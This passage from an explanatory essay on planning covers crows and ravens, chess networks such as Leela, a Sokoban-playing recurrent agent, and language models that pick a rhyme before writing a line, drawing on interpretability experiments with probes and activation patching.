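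Nine crows started the training, and four reached the test. Neptune chose correctly in 9 of 10 trials, Triton and Uranus in 7 each, and Saturn in 3. Chance would be 2 out of 10. The first three crows were still above chance when Boeckle and colleagues left the ball and the apple, which the birds never chose in the test, out of the chance calculation. Saturn's failure is hard to interpret because the same bird had done well in an earlier study. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (Gruber and colleagues, 2019) tested crows on using one tool to obtain another, and Saturn solved all 20 trials.

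The test excludes a fixed preference for one tool, and the crows showed no sign of learning during it. But they already knew which tool went with which apparatus, so remembering the platform might make a crow favour the stone, just as the reward-as-cue player in the two-step task chooses box A after a win at pink. The crow would need to remember what it saw five minutes earlier, but it wouldn't need to predict what the stone would do ten minutes later.

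The crows' choices in one part of the training do not rule this out. When the tube held apple and the box held meat, the four successful crows learned to leave the stick and take the meat, which was the best choice. But the box never contained meat when the tube did, so the rule "take meat if you see it, otherwise take the stick" would have worked in every trial.

Boeckle and colleagues consider an associative explanation unlikely, given the delays and the new apparatus, but they don't claim to have excluded it. Corda and Zapata are more confident. They require future-oriented behaviour to involve a genuine representation of the future and not to come from mere association, and they judge that the evidence from New Caledonian crows gives reasonable proof of both in some individuals. The evidence for foresight is stronger in the crows than in the ravens, but a remembered cue still seems a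 serious enough alternative explanation that the question remains open.

### What the definition requires

Whether the ravens planned under Osvath and Kabadayi's definition depends on what makes a decision "about" the future. If the decision only has to serve a need that the animal can't currently perceive, learned value is enough for planning. Lind's simulated birds then plan, as Lind himself says, although he adds that they can't simulate different outcomes. A dog that has learned to tidy its toys into a basket for a treat might also be planning, since Lind considers this the same kind of behaviour as the ravens' tool use.

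If a decision is about the future only when the animal represents what will happen, the definition is much closer to planning as the use of an internal model. Kabadayi and Osvath probably intend this reading, since their 2017 paper includes mentally representing a distant event among the skills that planning requires. But on this reading, the ravens' choices don't settle whether they planned, because a bird that didn't represent the consequences of its choices could have made the same ones.

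A better experiment would change the value of what the stone leads to without giving the raven any new experience of the stone. Suppose a raven has learned that a stone gets meat from an apparatus and that a bottle cap gets egg from a person. The experimenters let it eat meat until it refuses more, then let it choose between the stone and the bottle cap, with a 15-minute wait before it can use either. This is outcome devaluation, a method used with rats. Lind's simulated raven would choose the stone as often as before, because nothing has changed the stone's learned value. A raven that predicts the stone will get it meat should take the bottle cap. If the wait were 17 hours, that raven should choose as it did before the meal, because it will be hungry for meat again by then.

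A successor representation that links the stone to meat could also produce the switch after 15 minutes. To rule this out, experimenters could seal the apparatus while the raven watches, then offer the bird a choice between the stone and a small piece of food. A raven that plans should take the food, whereas learned value, a remembered cue or a successor representation learned before the sealing would still favour the stone. Boeckle and colleagues suggest a similar control for crows, in which someone visibly removes or destroys the apparatus. Sealing or destroying it would be better than removing it, because Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens had seen the apparatus disappear and later come back. Other ravens should watch the experimenters seal an unrelated box, in case seeing something sealed is enough to put a bird off the stone.

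Lind recommends running such tests without rewards, so that the animals can't learn the right answer during the test. Even then, only a raven's first choice after each change would be fully informative, so the experiment would need many more than five birds.

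## Chess networks that move without a search program

A raven may pick up a stone because the stone has acquired value, without working out what picking it up will lead to. A chess network that plays without a search program could choose its moves in the same way. It receives a position, passes signals through a fixed number of layers and outputs scores for the possible moves. No separate program tries out moves and examines the results, but the network might do something similar within its layers. Since 2024, researchers have looked for signs of this inside one such network.

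### Learning from an engine that searches

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to predict the judgements of Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and gave Stockfish a twentieth of a second per legal move to estimate the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The largest network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 270 million adjustable numbers in 16 layers.

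To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move. Each time, the network assigns probabilities to 128 ranges of winning chance, and the program uses them to compute a weighted average. If the network gives 70% to a range around 80% and 30% to a range around 60%, the move's value is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74%. The program plays the move with the highest value.

This network reached 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, a rating that Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was 2299. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search and 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, so memorization can't explain this score.

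The network isn't given the earlier moves of the game, so it can't detect when repeating a position will cause a draw. In winning positions it sometimes drifts, because several moves all fall into the top range and nothing makes it stick to one way of winning. It therefore lacks plans in Bratman's sense. A smaller version passed over a checkmate in three moves for one in five. Ruoss and colleagues worked around the drift by letting Stockfish choose when the top five moves all scored above 99%, so the network had a little help from a search program in games it was already winning. A chess master who looked at its games found occasional tactical mistakes.

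"Amortized" in the paper's title means that the computation for planning was done in advance, in this case by Stockfish. The network's outputs resemble cached values, but it can also produce them for positions that were not in its training data. The outputs don't show how the network computes them. It might recognise features of good moves or work through a few continuations internally.

### Future moves inside Leela

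Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such continuations in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. Leela normally uses tree search, but they studied its policy network without search. This network has 15 layers and a Lichess rating above 2600. Each layer has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what the network stores for a particular square, such as h4. A move's final score depends only on the final numbers for the squares where the move starts and ends.

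Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning first move and a best line at least three moves long (the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move). They discarded puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those, and puzzles that Leela got wrong. About 22,500 remained. The results therefore describe hard positions that Leela handles well and may not apply to its ordinary play.

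In one of these positions, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. The experiment went like this:

1. The researchers searched for a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. In this case, the change was on h6.
2. They ran Leela on the altered position and recorded its internal activity.
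3. They ran it on the original position, but replaced the activity on one square in one layer with the recorded activity.
4. They measured how far the score of the winning move fell, then repeated the procedure for other squares and layers.

In the early layers, replacing the activity on h6 did the most damage, as expected, since the two boards differ only there. In the late layers, the most important square was g6, where the knight lands. In the middle layers, it was h4, where the rook will go two moves later, even though h4 is neither the altered square nor part of the knight's move.

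The same pattern held on average. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the winning move. Replacing the activity on the third move's target square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the activity on the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, reduced them by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

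The researchers also found components that might carry this information. An *attention head* copies information between squares, and one head, labelled L12H12, often copies it from the third move's target square to the first move's. Cutting only that link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves, so a "rook head" links each square to those a rook could reach from it. In the position above, blocking the rook heads from carrying information out of h4 should hide what a rook there would attack. In puzzles with longer lines, blocking the heads that matched the piece making the third move reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

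Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to decode the third move. Given the square where the first move lands, the probe identified the third move's landing square with up to 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so most of the information came from what Leela had learned.

These results were good evidence in 2024 that Leela represents a future move and that its choice of move depends on that representation. They covered only one line of play per position, and Jenner and colleagues said they had not tested whether Leela compares several lines.

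### How far ahead, and along how many lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. The fifth move's square affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. Information about the seventh move was weak, though a probe could still decode it better from Leela than from an untrained network.

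Neither study found that the square of the opponent's reply had much influence of its own. This is a problem for the look-ahead interpretation, because whether a sacrifice works depends on the reply. But Cruz could decode the replies, so the network does contain the information. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter much, or that hiding the opponent's best defence doesn't make the first move look worse. The second suggestion seems right, since a player who overlooks a good defence will still want to attack.

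Cruz also found that the mechanism depends on the type of position. L12H12 is most active when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square, as in the example with the knight. When the player instead captures on the square the opponent has just moved to, L12H12 seems to play no part. The same pattern holds whether the moves are the first three, the third to fifth or the fifth to seventh, and L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate.

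To test whether Leela weighs alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, in which the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. But the probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's probability raises the others'. The experiment shows that the later moves in a line affect the probability of its first move. Unless the activity on the third move's squares represents outcomes, it doesn't show that the network compares predicted outcomes.

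Lin, Jin and colleagues traced which internal features of a newer Leela network raise or lower the probability of each candidate move (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, 2026). They found largely separate pathways for different moves, running in parallel. So if Leela compares lines, it doesn't examine them one after another, as a rat's hippocampus may do at a junction. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, apparently because it put too much weight on defending against threats. A program that searched one move deep would have found the checkmate.

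### Shea's two kinds of computation

*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea 2021) distinguishes two kinds of computational step, which gives us a more general way to ask what such a network is doing. In a *content-specific* step, a learned link leads from one particular content to another. Someone who knows dogs may go straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks". That step is reliable only because of what it is about, and it doesn't help us work out whether parrots fly. A *non-content-specific* step works the same way whatever the content. From "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" we can infer that Abe flies, and the same form of inference takes us from "all meerkats are skittish" to the conclusion that a particular meerkat is skittish.

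Shea thinks the steps between layers in a basic deep network are mostly content-specific, because training gives the network a large collection of particular responses. But he calls this an empirical question and notes that some parts of language transformers do fairly general jobs, such as attending to whichever word is the object of a sentence.

Leela seems to fall somewhere in between. Its rook heads apply the same geometry to many squares, but only for rooks. L12H12 does the same job at several distances into the future, but only for certain patterns of moves. The network's fixed depth also limits how general it can be. The Underground program can look up the next station as many times as a route requires, but Leela has 15 layers, each with its own learned connections, so it cannot repeat an operation indefinitely or use more layers for a harder position. It can work out a rook's moves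 at several stages only if it has learned to do so in several layers, which may be why Jenner and colleagues found rook heads throughout the network.

A fixed depth doesn't rule out planning a few moves ahead, though. The animal choosing between two corridors needs to predict only one step. Shea's distinction doesn't settle whether a network plans either, because it concerns how a system processes contents, not what those contents are. A content-specific link from "rook on h4" to "checkmate" would still represent what an action leads to. And as Shea points out, a model-free learner can update its cached values with a general formula.

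### Recognising a familiar combination

The main alternative to look-ahead is pattern recognition. Experienced players often recognize a sacrifice on sight. A network trained on millions of games might likewise have learned that a certain arrangement of knight, rook, pawns and king, including the rook's destination, makes the knight move good. If the network assembled this pattern partly on h4, a probe could read the future move from that square, and disturbing h4 would disrupt the pattern and weaken the knight move. L12H12 would then connect two parts of a familiar pattern, and the network would not need to compute that the rook gives checkmate.

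This explanation can account for the probe's results and the effect of replacing activity. Jenner and colleagues discarded puzzles that the weaker network solved, which removed patterns simple enough for that network, but a stronger network may have learned more patterns. The depth at which the effects occur doesn't rule out this explanation either. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines Maia, a network that imitates human players at a chosen level of skill. As the skill setting rises, the parts that matter most for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, lie in deeper layers. Forks are Jenner and colleagues' own example of a move that a network could choose from its shape alone.

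The blocked rook heads are harder to explain this way. They suggest that the network uses facts about what a rook *would* attack from a square it hasn't reached. A large enough set of patterns could include such facts, but as the patterns get smaller and combine more freely, the two explanations become harder to tell apart. If a network combines "the rook can reach h4" with "a rook on h4 would attack the king", and that combination wasn't in its training examples, it has worked out a consequence, even though it learned both facts from examples.

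Cruz says his evidence can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. That still seems a fair assessment of Leela, although matching whole positions to templates seems the least plausible form of pattern matching. The templates would have to cover a great variety of positions, and it would be a coincidence if so many of them relied on the same few heads.

### Solutions that the network drops

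Leela doesn't always play a winning line it has worked out. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activity at each layer through Leela's final output stage to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues.

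The signs of look-ahead were almost as strong in these puzzles as in solved ones. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one puzzle with a checkmate in two turns, the network gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8%, and cutting one link in L12H12 reduced this to 1.0%. So the information about the future move still supported the right choice, but something else outweighed it.

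Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. Most of the forgotten solutions involve sacrifices, and the network usually replaces them with quiet moves. When the researchers shifted its activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before.

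Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it devoted 93.1% of its visits to the right move. Training targets for such positions would therefore have favored the right move, but the positions were probably too rare for the network to learn an exception to its usual caution. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) instead presents the puzzles as a sign that imitating a search is the wrong training for a network that will play without one.

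This doesn't show that Leela never plans, just as people's habits in the two-step task don't show that people never plan. The network may combine some look-ahead with learned preferences, in proportions that vary with the position. But another result counts against thorough planning. Leela also has an output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move Leela chose. Leela's choice of move therefore didn't make full use of the network's ability to identify the better position when it received the new board as input.

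### Evidence that would separate the two

Unfamiliar positions help test whether a network uses general operations or learned patterns, because general operations should carry over to them better. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network on Stockfish's best moves. They left positions with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, out of the training data and later tested the network on them. They also tested it on Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, and on boards crowded with white rooks and knights.

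| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 4 rooks and 15 knights against a king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's knowledge of how pieces move is evidently quite general, but the quality of its moves is harder to judge. It held up well in the puzzles, which usually have only one good move. The large drops occurred where many moves may be about equally good, so choosing a different one from Stockfish isn't necessarily a mistake. Whole games show weakness more clearly. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that Ruoss and colleagues' network falls from a rating of 2750 to nearer amateur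 level in Chess960, although the pieces move as usual. But weaker play could also come from misjudging unfamiliar positions at the end of a line, which would hurt a planner too.

A more specific test would change only what a future move leads to. In the position with the knight sacrifice, researchers could replace the activity on h4 with activity from a board where a black bishop guards that square. If Leela works out the consequences of moves, it should rate the knight move lower and prefer whichever move is best when the rook can be captured. If the change only disrupted a pattern that Leela recognises, the rating of the knight move would still fall, but Leela would not favour that particular alternative.

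Researchers could also retrain the network, using only quiet positions, so that rooks move at most three squares. The rook on d4 could then no longer reach h4 in one move, and the sacrifice would fail. A network that applies its knowledge of rooks to future positions should stop playing the sacrifice at once, whereas one that recognises the combination should keep playing it until it has been trained on examples of such sacrifices failing. Continuing to sacrifice would be less conclusive than stopping, because Leela's rook heads are spread over many layers, and the retraining might correct those that handle the rook's present moves but not those that handle its future moves.

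## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan without being given a model

Unlike Leela's policy network, a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban runs the same layers several times before each move and carries its internal activity over to the next move. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a search program, but researchers have read planned routes from its activity, redirected those routes, and traced many of the weights that produce them.

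### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid of floor and walls and has to push every box onto a target. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, and she can't push a box out of a corner because walls occupy the squares she would need to stand on. Pushing a box into a corner that isn't a target therefore makes the level unsolvable, although she can still walk around and move the other boxes.

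In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 such levels. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates the numbers for a square by combining them with the numbers for neighbouring squares and a summary of the whole board. The network goes through its layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a *tick*. After the third tick, it outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future rewards.

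The training was model-free. The network was rewarded for getting boxes onto targets and for finishing a level, with a small penalty for every step. Training made an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network had estimated, and less likely if it led to less. MuZero has a separate function that predicts the result of an action, but no part of this network was designed to do this.

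### Judging a planner by its play

Guez and colleagues took what they call a behaviourist approach, judging whether the network plans by how it plays. They looked for three marks of planning:

- *Generalisation.* The network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. It had trained with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% with seven.
- *Learning from little data.* When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on those it had trained on. The gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points.
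- *Use of extra time.* The researchers made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more ticks to work on the same board. It then solved about 5% more of a set of harder levels. A simpler network with a memory did not improve.

They preferred these marks to a definition based on mechanism because a deep network might learn to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and they asked whether a definition should deny that such a network plans. But good play alone doesn't show whether a network looks ahead, as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network illustrates.

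Each mark could also have another explanation. Rules about small arrangements of walls and boxes would carry over to new levels, since the same arrangements recur. A network whose layout matches the board might learn quickly for that reason alone. Extra time might help even a reactive network with this layout, because detailed information spreads from each square to its neighbours, and more ticks let distant parts of the board affect the first move.

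### Arrows on the squares

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design and looked for plans in its internal activity. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. By this definition, the agent has to predict consequences somehow, but it doesn't need a separate model.

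They guessed that the network might store two facts about each square:

- whether the player will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction she will come next time
- whether she will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction the next push will go

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers trained simple probes to predict these values from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the contents of the square on the board. If the comparison probes had done as well, the information could have come from the visible position, without any computation by the network.

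For most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of a probe's answers of one kind that are right) with recall (the share of the real cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the player will push a box left from 16 squares. A probe marks ten squares as "left", and eight of them are right. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 score is about 0.62. These are the scores in the study, averaged over the five answers, with ranges that cover the three layers:

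| Fact predicted | Squares the probe could see | From the network | From the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's next approach | 1 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Player's next approach | 3 by 3 | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | 1 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box | 3 by 3 | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.52 |

Adding the neighbouring squares to the input helped the probes trained on the board much more than those trained on the network. The network therefore seems to store most of what it computes about a square in the numbers for that square.

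Bush and colleagues also tried to decode which action the network would take at each of the next ten steps. Probes given a whole layer did only somewhat better than probes given the board. So the plan resembles a map with arrows on it more than a timed list of moves.

### How the routes grow

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows after each tick, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met, and several could grow during the same tick. This is a form of *bidirectional search*, which suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

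The routes also changed when they would not have worked. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route for the box. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target, which was the only one the first box could reach. The second box's route then switched to a different target.

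The researchers also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept the old route. The network also planned routes in levels with no player on the board, though in some of these the arrows later disappeared.

The researchers selected these examples from levels they designed by hand, so the examples don't show how often the network revises a bad plan. Bush and colleagues also measured the plans in 1,000 ordinary games in which the player first stood still for five steps. Over those 15 ticks, the arrows became better predictors of how the player and the boxes later moved.

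Another test used levels with one box and target at the mouth of a corridor and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earned a point immediately but blocked the corridor. The network solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed two extra steps at 10 squares and three at 14. In the examples Bush and colleagues drew, a route grew back from the far box to the mouth of the corridor, and the plan for the near box then changed. This looks much more like search than a simple delay in information arriving from the far end, though such a delay could also explain the extra steps.

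### Changing the plan

The next experiment tested whether the network uses the arrows. Each trained probe contains a list of 32 numbers, w, for each possible answer. To insert an arrow, Bush and colleagues added the matching list to the network's numbers for that square:

new activity = old activity + w

The researchers used 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which the player could push one box along a short or a long route to a target. Without interference, the network chose the short route. They marked squares along the short route as "never" and put an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random lists of about the same size.

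| Layer changed | Player took long path | With random lists | Box took long route | With random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The arrows clearly affect what the network does, although success with the random lists varied a lot between lists. The intervention also worked less well without the "never" marks, especially for the player's path. So part of the effect came from closing the short route, which is a less specific change than suggesting a new one.

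Another test used corridor levels that the network never solved without extra time. Bush and colleagues put one arrow at the mouth of the corridor to indicate that the player would later step in. When they inserted it in the second layer, the network often solved the level, which required pushing the near box out of the way. The arrow contained no instruction about that box, so the network must have adjusted the rest of its plan to fit. This is better evidence of planning than simply following the arrow would be.

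The arrows appear early in training. Bush and colleagues examined a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. By the end of this period, probes could decode both facts almost as well as in the finished network. The network's ability to benefit from extra time developed alongside the arrows. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this shared timing is weaker evidence than the interventions.

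*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that in another network of this design, the benefit of extra time appeared within 70 million steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve more of those without the extra time. A smaller benefit therefore doesn't necessarily mean the network is planning less.

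### The weights that build the routes

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies how the network produces the arrows. The network's three layers contain 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and classed 59 as *path channels*, which hold the planned movements of boxes or the player. In a channel for pushes to the right, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. Anyone can read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

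When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the path channels from carrying information over from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

They then examined the weights that connect the channels, and found that the network builds a route roughly as follows:

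1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by placing the first arrows beside them.
2. Other weights extend the route. If a box will go right from one square, they strengthen the right arrow on the next square to the right, where the box will arrive. Another set works backward and strengthens the right arrow on the square to the left, from which the box could have come. Weaker connections let the route turn a corner.
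3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a route. The same extending weights can carry these numbers back along the route and erase it.
4. Arrows that point in different directions from the same square suppress one another until the strongest one wins.

In one level, a route growing backward from the target ran into a dead end. Negative numbers spread back from the wall and weakened the route, and a different branch then grew until it met the route from the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network's route went straight through it. So changing what the network registered as passable changed its plan as one would expect.

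The last stage is a crude comparison of routes. The strength of an arrow doesn't reflect the length of the route, unlike the strength of the spreading signal in Martinet's simulated rat. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer one. Some connections also favour one direction over another.

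Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained separately. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network of a different design, and preliminary signs of it in a simple version of Pac-Man.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried to repeat the work in a more unusual way. They gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans, without showing them the earlier findings or giving them internet access. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' paper. They did best at decoding and did not discover that the agent searches in both directions. This is only a partial replication. Chung is also an author of the original paper, which may have been in the training data of the language models behind the research agents.

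### Whether a model has to be a separate part

The plan is in the network's activity, but the internal model is harder to locate. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network's numbers for each square form an "implicit" model, because they match the board and can represent future pushes. But matching the board is only correspondence, and the arrows are the result of a calculation about what pushes do. The general knowledge used in that calculation is in the weights that extend and stop routes, where Taufeeque and colleagues find "some components of a transition model". Those weights are spread through all three layers.

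There is a good case for calling the extending weights a model, because they contain the same information as a transition table. A row of such a table for Sokoban might specify that a box pushed right from one square ends up on the next square to the right. The extending weights encode this rule, and the negative numbers at walls encode the exceptions. The network uses the same weights everywhere on the board, so it can apply them to squares and levels it has not encountered before. It also solved a larger level, 40 by 40 squares, with the extending weights multiplied by 1.4 and a new output stage to fit the board.

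On the other hand, the weights may just be a set of learned rules for drawing lines from boxes to targets. A conventional search program would work out the whole board after each push, including where the player and the other boxes were. The arrows only show where each box should go, and the network has to handle conflicts between routes by other means. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that the arrows resemble values, since strong ones mark good pushes and weak or negative ones mark bad pushes. So the weights might be spreading values across the board without predicting anything.

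This second reading still requires a model. The network can pass a value from one square back to the square before it only if its weights reflect which push leads from the earlier square to the later one. The formula for a model-based value also combines values with transitions. The network computes these values for levels it has never seen, so they are not cached from earlier attempts.

Calling the weights rules doesn't settle whether the agent has a model either, because a model doesn't have to be a separate part of the system in the way that MuZero's dynamics function is. Suppose a programmer removed the table from the Underground program and turned each station's rows into an instruction, such as "after examining Victoria, add Green Park and St James's Park to the list". The program would search the same stations in the same order and recommend the same trains. It would be strange to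 say that it had stopped planning because its knowledge of the network was now part of its search procedure.

But not every system whose behaviour reflects the effects of its actions should count as having an internal model, because then the robot that looks up its answers in a table of 11 rows would have one too. A reasonable requirement is that identifiable parts of the system contain information about what an action leads to, that the system uses this information across many situations, and that changing it changes the system's plans accordingly. The rewritten Underground program meets this requirement, because deleting Green Park from Victoria's instruction has the same effect as deleting a row did in the original program.

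The Sokoban network probably passes too, but the evidence is less direct, because the experiment with the wall changed the network's representation of one level, not its general knowledge of pushing. A more direct test would be to edit the weights for pushes to the right so that they placed the next arrow two squares away instead of one. If the network then produced routes suited to a game in which boxes slide two squares to the right, those weights would clearly be its model of that push. If the routes just stopped making sense, we would learn less, because the edit might have damaged something else.

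Even if the network passed this test, its model would be narrow, because its knowledge of what pushes do is closely tied to the one goal it learned to pursue. The routes start at boxes and targets, and training rewarded the network only for moving boxes onto targets. A transition table can be used for new goals, but the Sokoban network might need new training to trap a box in a corner on purpose, or to reach a particular square without moving any boxes.

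## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

Unlike the Sokoban agent, which moves boxes, a language model acts by adding words to a text. The model takes the text so far and gives every *token* (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) a probability of coming next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The immediate result of an action is trivial to predict, because writing "like" just adds "like" to the end of the text. Whether the text can still end well is much harder to predict. For example, after a writer puts "an", the next word can't be "teacher". So a language model would mostly be planning its own text, and a sign of planning would be that a word chosen for later in the text influences the words before it.

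### A rabbit before the line begins

Rhyming couplets are good for studying planning because the second line has to make sense and end with a particular sound. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had expected it to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end.

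The researchers examined the model's internal activity with a *transcoder*, an additional network that translates this activity into a long list of *features*. Most features are zero at any moment, and ideally each responds to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers then changed these features at the newline. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. In a test on 25 poems, the inserted word appeared as intended 70% of the time (Jacopin repeats this figure in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, 2026). The same change had no effect at other tokens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words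 in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder misses some words.

The middle of the line changed as well as the end. "Like a starving" leads up to an animal, and "a powerful" leads up to a habit. If only the last word had changed, it might have had no influence on how the model wrote the rest of the line.

### Two conditions for a hidden plan

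Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, base a definition on these two effects. A language model engages in *latent planning* if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that does two things:

- *Forward planning:* the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept, with at least one other token in between.
- *Backward planning:* the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that make the later one fit.

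They argue that being able to decode a model's future tokens from its activations is not enough to show that it plans. If a model always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

Forward planning isn't enough either, so the second condition excludes cases in which a model represents a later word early but chooses the words in between without using that representation. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model can choose "is" without identifying the city, so the representation probably has no effect on that word.

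### An accountant

Hanna and Ameisen tested the definition on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. They used 458 descriptions, 105 of which called for "an", and five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

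All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, whereas the largest correctly chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In a similar task about counting animals, the smaller models got the number right but wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", so their trouble wasn't just in working out the answer.

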